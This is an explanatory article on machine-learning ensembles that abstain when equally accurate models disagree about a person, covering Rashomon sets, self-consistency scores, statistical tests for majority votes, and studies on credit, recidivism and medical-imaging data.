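# Ensembles that abstain when equally accurate models disagree about a person

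## Why equally accurate models disagree about the same person

An abstaining ensemble is a collection of machine-learning models that classifies a person only when the models agree strongly enough. Otherwise it returns no prediction and leaves the case to another procedure, such as human review. Researchers have tested the design mostly on records of credit, income and criminal reoffending, and on medical images. Each model is a *classifier*, a program that learns from past cases to sort new ones into classes, usually two, such as "will repay" and "will default". A developer normally trains many classifiers, keeps the most accurate one and discards the rest. Some of the discarded models may be just as accurate overall but classify certain people the opposite way.

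### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman described the underlying problem in 2001 and named it after *Rashomon*, Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses to a crime give conflicting but believable testimony. Breiman was worried that if several models fit the data equally well but suggest different causes, nobody can tell the true cause from any one of them. Concern about conflicting predictions came later, once lenders and courts began to use such models on individuals.

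The *Rashomon set* makes the idea exact. Let F be a class of models (all linear classifiers, say), let err(f) be the share of cases that model f gets wrong, and let f₀ be the model in F with the lowest error. For a tolerance ε, the set is

R(ε) = { f in F : err(f) ≤ err(f₀) + ε }

If the best model errs on 20% of cases and ε is 0.01, every model in F with an error of 21% or less belongs to the set. Definitions of the set vary a little. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) measures error over the whole population and allows any reference model in place of f₀, even a flowchart already in use in an emergency room. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, count errors on the training data. They also explain that ε should usually be above zero because a model that does slightly worse in training may do best in deployment.

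Equally accurate models can disagree about a person because they can make their mistakes on different people. Suppose two models each misjudge two of ten loan applicants, so both are 80% accurate. If they misjudge the same two, they agree on all ten applicants. If the first model is wrong about Ana and Ben and the second about Carla and David, they disagree on those four, because with two classes a wrong prediction is the opposite of the right one. Four is the most they can disagree on. Marx and colleagues proved that a model whose error rate is within ε of the best model's, err(f₀), can reverse at most a fraction 2·err(f₀) + ε of the best model's predictions, which here is 2 × 0.2 + 0 = 0.4.

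Adding models gives more people conflicting predictions, even though no single pair can exceed that limit. The same paper gives an example with 100 data points and four linear classifiers, each wrong on a different 25 points. Any two classifiers disagree on 50 points, and every point gets conflicting predictions from some pair. *Predictive multiplicity* means that models of similar overall accuracy give the same person different predictions.

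Models with nearly equal accuracy also disagree about people in real data. Marx and colleagues studied the records that the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016 when it investigated COMPAS, a commercial tool for scoring a defendant's risk of reoffending. A linear classifier 1% less accurate than the best one reversed its predictions for more than 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on the choice of model.

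Equally accurate models can differ because developers choose which records to train on, which features to include and what type of model to fit, and because training can involve random resampling of the data or random starting values. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that if a model makes errors, another model may make the same number of errors on other people. In their artificial example, half the data points lie in a region where the two labels are evenly mixed and the features can't separate them. Models trained on fresh samples split close to evenly on those points and agreed on the others.

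Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) prove in *Model Multiplicity* that models must converge as their error approaches that of the best possible predictor, provided the cases are more predictable than coin flips. But models in use are far from that limit, and developers often gain accuracy by switching to more flexible models, which are more sensitive to chance differences in training. Disagreement can therefore increase as accuracy improves, even though the upper bound that Marx and colleagues derived for it falls.

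### Measuring agreement about one person

The percentages for COMPAS describe a whole dataset, but deciding when an ensemble should abstain requires a number for each person. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduce such a number with two people from the COMPAS data. They trained 100 logistic regressions, a standard model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, each on a different random resample of the same training records. All 100 models predicted that the first person would reoffend, but they split evenly on the second. If one of the models were picked at random, the second person would be equally likely to get either prediction.

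These 100 models form a *pool*, the finite collection of trained models that an ensemble uses. Cooper and colleagues kept every model that resampling produced without checking each one against an error tolerance, so the pool is not strictly a sample from a Rashomon set.

Their measure, *self-consistency*, is the share of pairs of models in the pool that give a person the same prediction. If B₀ of the B models predict one class and B₁ predict the other, then

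self-consistency = 1 − 2·B₀·B₁ / (B·(B − 1))

The formula comes from counting pairs of models. A pool of B models contains B(B − 1)/2 pairs (4,950 for 100 models), and B₀·B₁ of them disagree.

- For a 100–0 split no pair disagrees, and self-consistency is 1.
- For a 90–10 split 900 pairs disagree, and self-consistency is about 0.82.
- For a 50–50 split 2,500 pairs disagree, and self-consistency is about 0.495.

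The last figure is just under one half because a model is never paired with itself, so each model agrees with 49 others and disagrees with 50. The scale therefore runs from about 0.5 to 1. The score drops faster than the size of the majority might suggest, with an 80–20 split scoring only 0.68. Frohnapfel and colleagues use a simpler related measure, the *conflict ratio*, which is the minority's share of the votes and runs from 0 to 0.5.

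The share of people like the second individual depends heavily on the data and the models. When Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests (each a combination of many decision trees) on COMPAS, about half the people in the test set scored below 0.7, and nearly a quarter scored roughly 0.5. On a standard benchmark for predicting income, most people scored above 0.9.

In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) also found much less conflict than the COMPAS figures would suggest. They studied RisCanvi, the risk tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, by building 78 alternative scoring models of similar accuracy and testing them on people released in 2019. Two models drawn at random agreed about a random person 91% of the time, and for nearly 70% of people all 78 gave the same prediction. Models this accurate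 could have disagreed much more. Singh and Castillo also derived the lowest average self-consistency that a pool can have, given its average error. For the two models and ten applicants above, this bound is 0.6, the case where four people in ten get opposite answers. For 78 models that err on 35% of people, roughly the error of the basic scoring models in the same study, it is about 0.54.

The Catalan models put widely different weights on each feature, but they mostly agreed because their mistakes fell largely on the same people. The remaining disagreements were concentrated among people whose scores were close to the cut-off. Singh and Castillo suggest it may have helped that they required every model to keep error rates similar across demographic groups and never to lower a person's risk score in response to a worse record. The COMPAS results are therefore a poor guide to how much disagreement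 a given institution will find, so each institution has to measure its own.

### Why a majority vote does not settle the matter

The traditional way to combine a pool of models is by majority vote. Breiman's *bagging*, short for bootstrap aggregating, trains models on random resamples of the data and returns the class most of them predict. This often improves accuracy, since the quirks of individual models tend to cancel out, but it does little for a person on whom the models are almost evenly split. With 101 models, a vote of 51 to 50 produces the same output as a vote of 101 to 0. Cooper and colleagues note that two more models might have reversed the closer result. An even number of models can also tie, in which case the prediction depends on a convention. Black and colleagues, for example, define the majority vote so that a tie counts as class 1.

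Many people object when such an accident settles a serious matter. Suppose a bank rejects an applicant using a model trained from random seed 17 (the number that starts a computer's random draws), and seed 18 would have produced an equally accurate model that accepted her. The bank can tell her which features counted against her, but it has no reason to give for using one model over the other, since accuracy, the usual reason, does not distinguish them. Black and colleagues describe this as a crisis in justifiability. Their complaint is about arbitrariness rather than chance itself. They call a choice arbitrary when nobody considered it or perhaps even knew it existed, and random when someone deliberately left it to chance, as in a lottery for public housing among equally needy families. Meyer and colleagues (2024) class the problem as one of procedural fairness, which concerns how a decision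 was reached, whatever its outcome.

The objection has some support in law. Black and colleagues read two American statutes on consumer credit as attempts to guard against careless or capricious lending decisions. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document performance for specific persons as well as overall, and that heavy disagreement among comparable models about a person is evidence of poor performance for that person. No case law yet supports their reading.

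Some philosophers argue that arbitrariness is a problem only when many institutions rely on the same algorithm, so that a person rejected by one lender cannot borrow from another. Black and colleagues reply that the credit statutes apply whether or not another lender is available. The philosophers' argument is also weaker for prisons and courts, because a prisoner cannot take his case to a competing parole board.

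### Predicting or abstaining

Abstaining ensembles give up the assumption that every person must get a prediction. All of them follow the same four steps:

1. Train a pool of models, for instance on different resamples of the data.
2. Apply every model to the person and score how far the predictions disagree.
3. Compare the score with a threshold fixed in advance.
4. Return the majority's prediction if the score passes, and otherwise abstain.

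The main designs differ at the second and third steps. The selective ensemble that Emily Black, Klas Leino and Matt Fredrikson published in 2022 predicts only if a statistical test shows that the majority is reliable, while the ensemble of Cooper and colleagues requires a minimum level of self-consistency, called kappa. At their illustrative kappa of 0.75, only the first of their two COMPAS individuals gets a prediction.

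The ensemble makes predictions for some people, the *decided group*, and abstains on the rest, the *undecided group*. The *abstention rate* is the percentage of people who are undecided, so if the ensemble abstains on 150 of 1,000 applicants, the rate is 15%. Researchers also calculate the rate separately for men and women, or for different ethnic groups, because an ensemble may abstain far more often on one group than another.

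Two kinds of error can be compared across groups. The *false positive rate* is the share of people whose true outcome is negative but whom the model predicts positive. In the COMPAS data, it is the share of people who did not reoffend but whom the model marked as future reoffenders. The *false negative rate* is the share of people whose true outcome is positive but whom the model predicts negative. A model can have the same overall error for two groups and still wrongly flag members of one group much more often.

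Abstention makes both rates harder to interpret, because Cooper and colleagues calculate them only for people who receive a prediction. If a single model wrongly flags 20 of the 100 people in a demographic group who did not reoffend, its false positive rate is 20%. An ensemble might make the same predictions but abstain on 30 of those 100 people, including 15 of the 20 wrongly flagged. It would then make 5 errors among the remaining 70 people, and the rate would fall to about 7%. The ensemble would have withheld 15 wrong predictions and 15 correct ones without improving any prediction.

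A high self-consistency score does not mean that a prediction is right, because the formula does not include the true outcome. If the two models in the loan example misjudge the same two applicants, all ten people score a perfect 1, including the two who get the wrong answer. In Catalonia, too, the models agreed so often partly because they made the same mistakes. Faulty records can lead a whole pool of models to make the same mistakes. Singh and Castillo point out that COMPAS uses new arrests as a stand-in for new crimes, although arrest rates are often unequal across demographic groups. A hundred models trained on such records can all learn to predict arrest, and agree completely about a person who will be arrested but has committed no crime.

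## Assembling the pool of models

Self-consistency depends on the pool of models as well as the person. One set of 100 models may agree about a loan applicant while another set, trained on the same records and just as accurate, splits evenly. Anyone who builds an abstaining ensemble therefore has to decide what to vary between training runs, how many models to train and which to keep.

### What varies between the models

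*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) treats training as a pipeline that takes in a random state and returns a model. The random state includes everything that might have turned out differently, such as the training sample, the starting values and the order of the records. Each model in the pool comes from a separate draw of that state. A choice that the designer holds fixed cannot cause disagreement within the pool, even if the choice was arbitrary.

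The random seed is the easiest thing to vary. A neural network starts with random *weights* (the numbers that training adjusts) and improves them on small batches of records, usually in shuffled order. Many networks also use *dropout*, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on a few of them. If two networks differ only in their seeds and disagree about a patient, the disagreement comes from randomness in training rather than from the data or a decision by the developer. Changing the seed makes little difference to logistic regression, because its training normally reaches the same solution from any starting point.

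The pool can also include models that are each trained on all the records but one, with a different record missing each time. If an applicant's prediction changes from one model to another, it depended on whether one other person's record was in the training data. Black and colleagues varied both random seeds and single records in their experiments.

Bootstrap resampling disturbs the data much more. The program draws records at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, until the sample reaches the chosen size. A sample as large as the original dataset contains about 63% of the original records, some several times. The resamples stand in for other datasets that the institution might have collected from the same population, so disagreement between models trained on them reflects who happened to be in the data.

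Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. When models disagree because their hyperparameters differ, the disagreement comes from a choice that another competent developer might have made differently. The same is true of choices made while preparing the data. In *Data as a Lever*, Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2026) studied *imputation*, the filling of gaps in records, on an income prediction task. The share of people exposed to conflicting predictions ranged from 14% to 24%, depending on the imputation method. Many pools would not include this variation, because designers usually fill the gaps once, before they train any of the models.

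Enumeration and constrained search can both build a pool without rerunning ordinary training. Enumeration lists every model of a given kind that meets the accuracy requirement. It is feasible only for simple kinds, such as sparse decision trees (trees with few branches) on yes-or-no features, for which the TreeFarms algorithm can produce the complete Rashomon set. Singh and Castillo used constrained search in their prison study, running an optimisation program to find scoring systems with whole-number weights. The program minimised the largest gap in error rates between demographic groups while keeping overall error within ε of a starting model's. They kept every model it found whose gap was within 5% of the best, and restarted it from ten different models for variety. Any models that disagree in such a pool already meet the institution's other requirements.

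### Pools with and without an accuracy filter

A *Rashomon pool* contains only models that pass an accuracy filter. Frohnapfel and colleagues describe a method that works for any type of model. They find the most accurate model, train many others while varying both the data and the hyperparameters, and discard those whose accuracy is more than ε below the best. A *bootstrap pool*, such as the one Cooper and colleagues use, has no accuracy filter. The selective ensemble has none either and uses every model it trains.

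One reason to filter out poor models is that their disagreement is weak evidence of arbitrariness. If a bank would never have used a model, it hardly matters that the model would have accepted an applicant whom the bank rejected. But the bank's own model came from the same procedure, and applicants have reason to care if that procedure often produces poor models. Filtering changes what disagreement in the pool measures, from how much a prediction depends on accidents of the procedure to how much it depends on the choice among models that the institution could defend as equally good.

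Even a Rashomon pool contains only the good models that the designer's method found. Singh and Castillo therefore call their scores procedural. They leave open what they call the existential question: whether any admissible model would reverse a given person's prediction. Agreement among all the models in a pool does not answer this question, which requires a separate search for each person.

The source of variation also affects how many models pass the filter and how much those models disagree. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 neural networks on three tabular and two image datasets. In separate pools, they varied the starting weights, the batch order, the dropout pattern, or all three. On the tabular data, varying the starting weights produced the widest spread of accuracies, so the fewest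 networks passed the filter, but those that passed disagreed the most. Varying the batch order or dropout pattern generally left more networks in the pool, with less disagreement among them.

The measure was *ambiguity*, the share of cases on which at least two models in the pool differ. Adding a model can never lower it, yet the larger pools had less ambiguity, which makes the result stronger than if the pools had been equal in size. When all three sources varied at once, the results closely followed those for starting weights alone.

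The pattern was much weaker for images. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, ambiguity was typically below 20% whichever source varied. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object, it reached about 50%. Varying the batch size from 32 to 256 had a smaller effect. Larger batches lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about one point and slightly reduced the number of networks that passed at a given tolerance.

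### Setting epsilon

Most researchers choose a fixed ε, and their choices differ widely. Apicella and colleagues tried ten values from 0.001 to 0.03. On one of their test sets, which had 1,000 cases, the lowest value allows one extra error and the highest allows 30. Frohnapfel and colleagues used values between 0.02 and 0.1 in their main experiments. Their best decision tree for predicting employment was 77.6% accurate, so with ε at 0.1 they accepted trees that were only 67.6% accurate. Few employers or lenders would call those two models equally good. In some further experiments they set ε just high enough for at least 200 of 2,000 models to pass, which guarantees a usable pool but doesn't take into account how much accuracy an institution is willing to lose.

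In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) based the tolerance for differences in accuracy on the size of the test set. They trained 50 networks for each combination of medical dataset and network design and used the most accurate as the reference. For each model, they calculated a *Clopper-Pearson interval*, a range of true error rates compatible with the number of mistakes the model made. They counted a model as indistinguishable from the reference if their intervals overlapped.

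The intervals are wide when there are few test cases. For one network design, the best model misread 15 of 156 breast ultrasound images, or 9.6%. The rule would have excluded another model only if it misread at least 34, or 21.8%. On 3,421 images of blood cells, the best model of the same design had an error of 0.7%, and the cut-off was 1.4%. The rule allowed a gap of about 12 percentage points on the ultrasound images but less than one point on the blood cells. A fixed tolerance of one point would have been far stricter than the rule for the ultrasound images and slightly looser for the blood cells.

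Two models can differ in accuracy even when a test fails to tell them apart. A network that makes twice as many mistakes as the best one passes the ultrasound filter because 156 images are too few to reveal the difference. Across the 1,000 networks in Lockfisch and colleagues' main experiments, the rule excluded only two. They acknowledge that checking whether intervals overlap can miss real differences, and they also ran *McNemar's test*, which compares two models case by case and counts only the cases that exactly one of them gets right.

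Suppose two models are tested on 10,000 patients and both misjudge the same 400. The first alone misjudges another 10, and the second alone misjudges another 40. Their error rates are 4.1% and 4.4%, and the confidence intervals overlap substantially. But if the models were equally accurate, a split as uneven as 10 to 40 would be very unlikely.

The choice of test can change the pool greatly. The interval rule excluded only two networks, both from a group of 50 with the same design, trained to read abdominal CT scans. By McNemar's test, only about 12% of the other 49 were indistinguishable from the best one on the test images. The interval rule admits too many networks, but this comparison probably excludes too many, since the best of 50 owes part of its lead to luck.

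A designer also has to decide whether the error limit moves with the best model. If one way of filling gaps in the data gives a best error of 20% and another gives 22%, a relative tolerance of three points sets the limits at 23% and 25%. With a single limit of 23% for both, the second pool can include only models within one point of its best. Ganesh and colleagues prove, for datasets that differ in one record and under certain assumptions, that under a shared limit the dataset with the harder record has a Rashomon set no larger than the other's. Earlier work had found more conflict on noisier tasks, but it let the limit vary with the task. The same data can therefore appear to cause more or less disagreement, depending on how the designer defines a good model.

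### What a tolerance allows in principle

Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, worked out how much disagreement a given ε permits when nothing restricts the type of model. They treat a model simply as a list of yes-or-no answers for N people, so there are 2ᴺ possible models. Let p be the true probability that a person's outcome is positive. The best possible model answers yes whenever p is above 0.5. Reversing its answer for one person lowers the expected number of correct answers by

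w = |2p − 1|

Reversing the prediction for someone whose probability is 0.5 doesn't change the expected number of correct answers, and reversing it for someone whose probability is 0.9 lowers that number by 0.8. A list of predictions belongs to the Rashomon set if its reversals lower the expected number of correct answers by at most ε·N in total.

To draw from this set evenly, the researchers start with the best model's answers and go through the people in random order. If reversing a person's answer would keep the total within the limit, they reverse it with probability one half. Otherwise they keep the best model's answer. After many passes, every list in the set is equally likely to come up. The true probabilities are unknown in practice, so they estimate them with logistic regression.

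They also proved that in a large dataset the chance that a randomly drawn model reverses a person's prediction approaches

q = 1 / (1 + exp(C·w))

where C depends on ε and on how certain the predictions in the dataset are overall. If C is 10, the chance is one half for a person with p = 0.5, about 12% for p = 0.6 and about 0.03% for p = 0.9. A larger ε lowers C, which spreads the reversals to people whose outcomes are more predictable. In German credit data, a low tolerance left almost everyone with a probability below 0.4 or above 0.6 untouched. At a higher one, people anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9 had a noticeable chance of reversal.

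With ε at 0.02, the average model reversed 12% of the best model's predictions in the German credit data, 7% in a standard income dataset and 5% in a set of health records. If a share q of the models in a large pool reverse a person's prediction, that person's self-consistency is 1 − 2q(1 − q), or about 0.79 when q is 0.12.

Dai and colleagues found that in a large dataset, the average model is nearly as inaccurate as the tolerance allows. There are far more ways to make many reversals than to make few, so almost all the lists lie close to the limit. Sampling evenly with ε set at 0.02 therefore typically yields models nearly two percentage points less accurate than the best. These figures can't be used to predict the results from an ordinary pool, because no training method would produce most of the lists.

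### How many models are enough

The variety of models in a pool matters more than their number. Frohnapfel and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which half the points had labels set by a coin flip. When 10,000 decision trees were all trained on the same 8,000 points, they tended to agree even on the points with random labels, so the pool badly underestimated the conflict. A pool of 200 trees, each trained on a bootstrap sample of 800 points, gave an estimate close to the correct value. Both pools varied the trees' hyperparameters in the same way, so the difference came from the training data.

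A repeat of the comparison used census data about employment, with up to 253 trees in each pool. Training every tree on the same records again revealed the least conflict. Hiding one of the 13 features from each tree helped little. Bootstrapping the records or adding slight noise to the features worked about as well as giving each tree a fresh sample of people.

A small pool can reveal nearly as much conflict as a complete enumeration. On a version of the COMPAS data with only yes-or-no features, TreeFarms listed more than two million trees within the tolerance, and these gave conflicting predictions for 52% of people. A pool of 500 trees, with varied hyperparameters and bootstrap samples, gave conflicting predictions for 48%.

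Ambiguity is a lenient test, however, because it counts a person as conflicted if even one tree disagrees, whereas abstention depends on how the votes divide. When the researchers counted only people with a sizeable minority vote, the small pools tended to find too many on COMPAS and on a dataset of student dropouts, and too few on a European social survey, though the researchers consider these deviations small. The enumeration is also not an obvious standard for vote shares, because it weights every tree equally, including many that no developer's usual procedure would produce.

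A small pool of models is good enough for estimating how much conflict a dataset contains, but risky for deciding whether to abstain on one applicant, because an average over a whole dataset stabilizes with far fewer models than one person's score does. Singh and Castillo drew random subsets of 5 to 25 models from their pool and found that average self-consistency stayed well above its theoretical minimum at every size. But with five models, one person's score can only be 1 (a 5–0 split), 0.6 (4–1) or 0.4 (3–2). Suppose that 80% of all the models a procedure could produce would accept an applicant. Five models drawn at random will be unanimous about her 33% of the time, ten models 11% of the time and 100 models practically never.

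Apicella and colleagues checked their pool size by resampling from their networks and estimating the share that pass the filter. The typical standard deviation of this estimate fell from 0.097 with 10 networks to 0.046 with 50 and 0.032 with 100. The share does not directly measure disagreement, and they caution that 100 networks may not be enough elsewhere.

### The least agreement a pool can have

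Singh and Castillo counted mistakes to find the lowest average self-consistency that a given average error allows. If r of the B models misjudge a person and the other B − r judge correctly, then r(B − r) pairs of models disagree about that person.

Averaged over everyone, r equals Bμ, where μ is the pool's average error. The most pairs disagree when the mistakes are spread as evenly as possible across people. In a pool of ten, if four models misjudge one person and one misjudges another, 24 + 9 = 33 pairs disagree. Moving one mistake from the first person to the second raises the total to 21 + 16 = 37.

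Since r must be a whole number, the most even distribution puts everyone at one of the two whole numbers on either side of μ. If δ is the fractional part of μ, a share δ of people take the higher number and the rest the lower. The average number of disagreeing pairs is then μ(B − μ) − δ(1 − δ). Dividing by the total number of pairs, B(B − 1)/2, gives

average self-consistency ≥ 1 − [μ(B − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [B(B − 1)/2]

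With ten models and an average error of 25%, μ is 2.5 and δ is 0.5, so two models are wrong about each person in one half of the population and three are wrong about each person in the other half. The average number of disagreeing pairs per person is 2.5 × 7.5 − 0.25 = 18.5 out of 45, and the bound is 1 − 18.5/45, or about 0.59. With 100 models and the same average error, the bound rises to about 0.62.

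In this extreme case the majority is right about everyone, because at most three of the ten models are wrong about any one person. Yet nobody's self-consistency exceeds 0.65, so an ensemble with a kappa of 0.75 would abstain on everyone.

The lower bound on average self-consistency holds for any pool, filtered or not, but it does not guarantee a minimum for any one person. The designer of a Rashomon pool can calculate a bound before training the pool, because its average error cannot exceed the best model's error plus ε. With a best error of 25% and an ε of 0.01, ten models must have an average self-consistency of at least 0.58. For a bootstrap pool, the designer has to train the models and measure their error first.

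### The designer's influence

Real pools usually fall between this minimum and full agreement, and the designer partly determines where. Frohnapfel and colleagues compared pools person by person in the employment data. Although every tree had passed the same accuracy filter, the conflict ratios from the pool trained on a single sample differed clearly from those of the bootstrap pools. The bootstrap pools also split nearly evenly on more people than the pools trained on fresh samples did, probably because each bootstrap sample was smaller and gave a less stable tree.

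A lender can therefore manipulate how often it abstains without changing its threshold for abstaining. It can abstain less by training every model on the same records and varying only the seed, or send more cases to human reviewers by using small bootstrap samples or a large ε. A more defensible rule is to vary whatever the institution could just as reasonably have done differently. If a bank retrains its model every year on new customers, its pool should include models trained on resampled data, because next year's sample may well reverse an applicant's prediction even when models trained with a hundred different seeds all give the same one.

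## Testing whether the majority vote is reliable

Suppose ten models vote 8–2 to accept a loan applicant. It may be that about 80% of the models the training process could produce would accept her. Or it may be that only half would, and these ten happened to include more of them. In that case, ten models would split 8–2 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 11% of the time. Black and colleagues designed the selective ensemble to distinguish these cases. They treat the votes as a sample from all the models the training process could produce, and the ensemble predicts only if the sample is lopsided enough to show which answer most of those models would give.

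### From votes to a prediction

The developer trains n models from independently drawn random states and counts their votes for each class the person could be assigned. For the two classes with the most votes, the ensemble calculates a *p-value*, the probability that fair coin tosses, one for each vote these two classes received, would split at least this unevenly in either direction. If the p-value is at most alpha, the ensemble returns the class with the most votes. Otherwise it abstains.

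With two classes and m votes for the losing one, the p-value is

p = 2 · [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,m)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k models out of n. A 9–1 vote gives 2 × (1 + 10)/1,024, or 0.021, which passes at the usual alpha of 0.05. An 8–2 vote adds C(10,2) = 45 to the bracket and gives 0.109, which fails. Five models can never pass, because even a unanimous vote gives 2/32 = 0.0625. The smallest pool that can pass has six models, and all six must agree.

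| Models | Votes needed at alpha 0.05 | p-value of that vote | Votes needed at alpha 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | impossible | – | impossible |
| 10 | 9 | 0.021 | 10 |
| 15 | 12 | 0.035 | 13 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.041 | 17 |
| 100 | 61 | 0.035 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 532 | 0.046 | 542 |

At alpha 0.05, the majority needed for significance falls from 90% with ten models to 53% with a thousand, because smaller leads are detectable in larger samples. The p-value therefore depends on the number of models as well as the size of the majority. A 60% majority has a p-value of 0.75 in a pool of 10 and 0.057 in a pool of 100. This matters for work that uses the p-value to score uncertainty about a person, such as *FairlyUncertain* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2024).

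The test has to be two-sided because the votes determine which class the ensemble tests. If the training process is evenly split between two classes, either may come out ahead by luck, so a one-sided test would have two chances to find a false winner. More classes offer more chances, but they don't require a stricter test. *Rank Verification for Exponential Families* (Hung and Fithian, 2016) proves that a two-sided comparison of the winner with the runner-up is enough for any number of candidates. Its example is a poll of 890 Iowa Republicans from February 2016, in which Donald Trump had about 276 votes and Ted Cruz 214. If the two had really been tied, their 490 votes would have split this unevenly only 0.6% of the time, so Trump's lead passes the test without a correction for the other candidates.

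The test compares only the votes for the two most popular classes. When ten models sort a picture into one of ten kinds of clothing, an 8–1–1 vote passes because the comparison is 8 to 1, while an 8–2 vote fails.

### What the theorem guarantees

The *true majority* for a person is the class that most models from the training process would predict if one could train an unlimited number of them. Black and colleagues call it the mode prediction. Their main theorem says that for any person,

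Pr(the ensemble predicts, and its prediction contradicts the true majority) ≤ alpha

where the probability is over the random training of the pool.

With two classes, the actual risk is well below alpha. Hung and Fithian showed that with k candidates the risk is at most alpha × (1 − 1/k), which is half of alpha when k is two. The risk is lower still because votes come in whole numbers. With ten models, the chance of nine or more votes for the wrong class is at most 11/1,024, or 1.1%. Hung and Fithian note that a user can raise the test's threshold to alpha × k/(k − 1) and keep the original guarantee. With two classes, a user can therefore test at 0.1 and keep the risk within 5%. Five unanimous models would then pass, so five-model pools fail partly because the test is stricter than the theorem requires.

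Black and colleagues also describe the guarantee as covering any person on whom the ensemble does not abstain, which is stronger than what they prove. Suppose 51% of all possible models would accept an applicant. An ensemble of ten models makes a prediction for her only 2.2% of the time, and 42% of those predictions contradict the true majority. The theorem still holds because it bounds the chance of both predicting and contradicting the majority, which is only 0.9%. An applicant who has received a prediction therefore cannot take alpha as the chance that it contradicts the majority.

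With three or more classes, the test's error rate may also exceed alpha among the cases that a particular class wins. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) gives an example with three candidates in which this happens to Hung and Fithian's test for one of the candidates.

The guarantee also assumes a freshly trained pool for each applicant, but a bank would normally train one pool and use it for everyone. Averaged over all the pools the bank might have trained, at most a fraction alpha of applicants get a prediction that contradicts the true majority. But because the same ten models vote on every applicant, an unlucky pool can make this mistake about many similar applicants.

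The true majority may be wrong. Black and colleagues acknowledge that a training process can produce models that misclassify the same people every time. Lockfisch and colleagues found such errors in medical imaging, where every network in a pool of 50 gave some images the same wrong diagnosis. A unanimous vote of 50 has a p-value of about two in a quadrillion, so the selective ensemble would return the wrong diagnosis at any reasonable alpha. Larger, more accurate networks made fewer of these unanimous errors on abdominal CT scans and OCT scans.

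Adding models makes a majority vote more certain to return whichever answer is most common, even if that answer is wrong. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) proves this for language models that answer a question many times and return the most common answer. On 6.6% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark, the model produced the correct answer at least once but lost the vote because it produced a wrong answer more often.

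### Seven datasets

Black and colleagues tested the design on German and Taiwanese credit records, an American income dataset, brain recordings of seizures, patient records for choosing a dose of the blood thinner warfarin, and pictures of clothing and colon tissue. For each tabular dataset, they trained 500 neural networks that differed only in their random seeds and another 500, each with a different record left out of its training data. For each image dataset, they trained 200 of each kind. They then drew ensembles of 5, 10, 15 and 20 models from these networks, with 24 ensembles of each size for tabular data and 10 for images. They compared the ensembles' predictions on the test data pair by pair.

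The table gives results for networks with different seeds at an alpha of 0.05, with accuracy figures for pools of ten. The last two columns are derived from the published averages, which is possible because when a selective ensemble makes a prediction, it returns the same class as an ordinary vote. These derived figures are approximate, especially where few cases are undecided.

| Dataset | Cases on which single networks conflict | Undecided, 10 models | Undecided, 20 models | Accuracy of plain vote, all cases | Accuracy, decided | Accuracy of plain vote, undecided |
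|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 57.0% | 29.1% | 16.5% | 74.6% | 81% | 58% |
| Income | 8.7% | 4.3% | 2.4% | 84.3% | 86% | 53% |
| Taiwanese credit | 8.2% | 3.9% | 2.3% | 82.2% | 83% | 56% |
| Seizures | 6.0% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 97.5% | 99% | 58% |
| Warfarin dose | 9.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% | 68.8% | 69% | 56% |
| Clothing | 6.1% | 5.9% | 3.6% | 92.0% | 94% | 54% |
| Colon tissue | 3.7% | 3.2% | 1.9% | 92.8% | 94% | 44% |

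No two selective ensembles gave the same case different classes. Ordinary majority-vote ensembles of ten models each contradicted one another on 23.4% of people in the German data and 3.1% in the income data.

The German data, with only 1,000 records, show the drawback of abstaining most clearly. On average, a ten-model ensemble predicted for about 142 of the 200 people in the test set and was right about 115 of them, or 81%. It abstained on the other 58. A plain vote would have been right about 34 of those 58, only slightly better than chance, and wrong about 24, so its accuracy over all 200 people was lower, at 74.6%. If an abstention counts as an error, as it does in the accuracy figures that Black and colleagues emphasise, the selective ensemble's accuracy is only 57.6%.

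Doubling the pool to 20 models cut the undecided share to 16.5%, but accuracy on the decided group fell to about 80%. The larger pool needs only a 75% majority instead of 90%, so some weaker predictions count as decided. A stricter alpha raises the undecided share. At 0.01, a pool of ten must be unanimous, and the undecided share of the German data rose to 44.9%. Going from 15 models to 20 at that level cut the share only from 27.8% to 27.0%, because the required majority falls only from 87% to 85%.

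The source of variation between networks mattered about as much as the number of networks. When the networks' training data differed by one record, ensembles of ten abstained on 15.1% of people in the German data. This was about half as many as when the networks differed by seed, because the networks varied less.

Models that agree on a prediction may still reach it for different reasons. Black and colleagues proved that two networks can classify everyone identically but differ almost everywhere in their *gradients*, which measure how the output responds to small changes in each feature. Many methods of explaining a prediction rely on gradients. On the German data, networks trained with different seeds shared, on average, just over one of their five most important features for the same person. This was barely more than a single network's explanations for two different people had in common.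 A bank could therefore retrain its model, reject the same applicant again and give her mostly different reasons. Averaging the explanations over an ensemble made them more alike, and adding models increased the similarity. Abstention helped further where it was frequent, as in the German data, because it removed the people with the least stable explanations.

### Can abstention itself be arbitrary?

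The finding of zero inconsistency depends on how one counts abstentions. Black and colleagues count a disagreement only when both ensembles predict and their predictions differ, so an abstention never counts as a disagreement. Their five-model ensembles also scored zero inconsistency, because they abstained on every case in every dataset.

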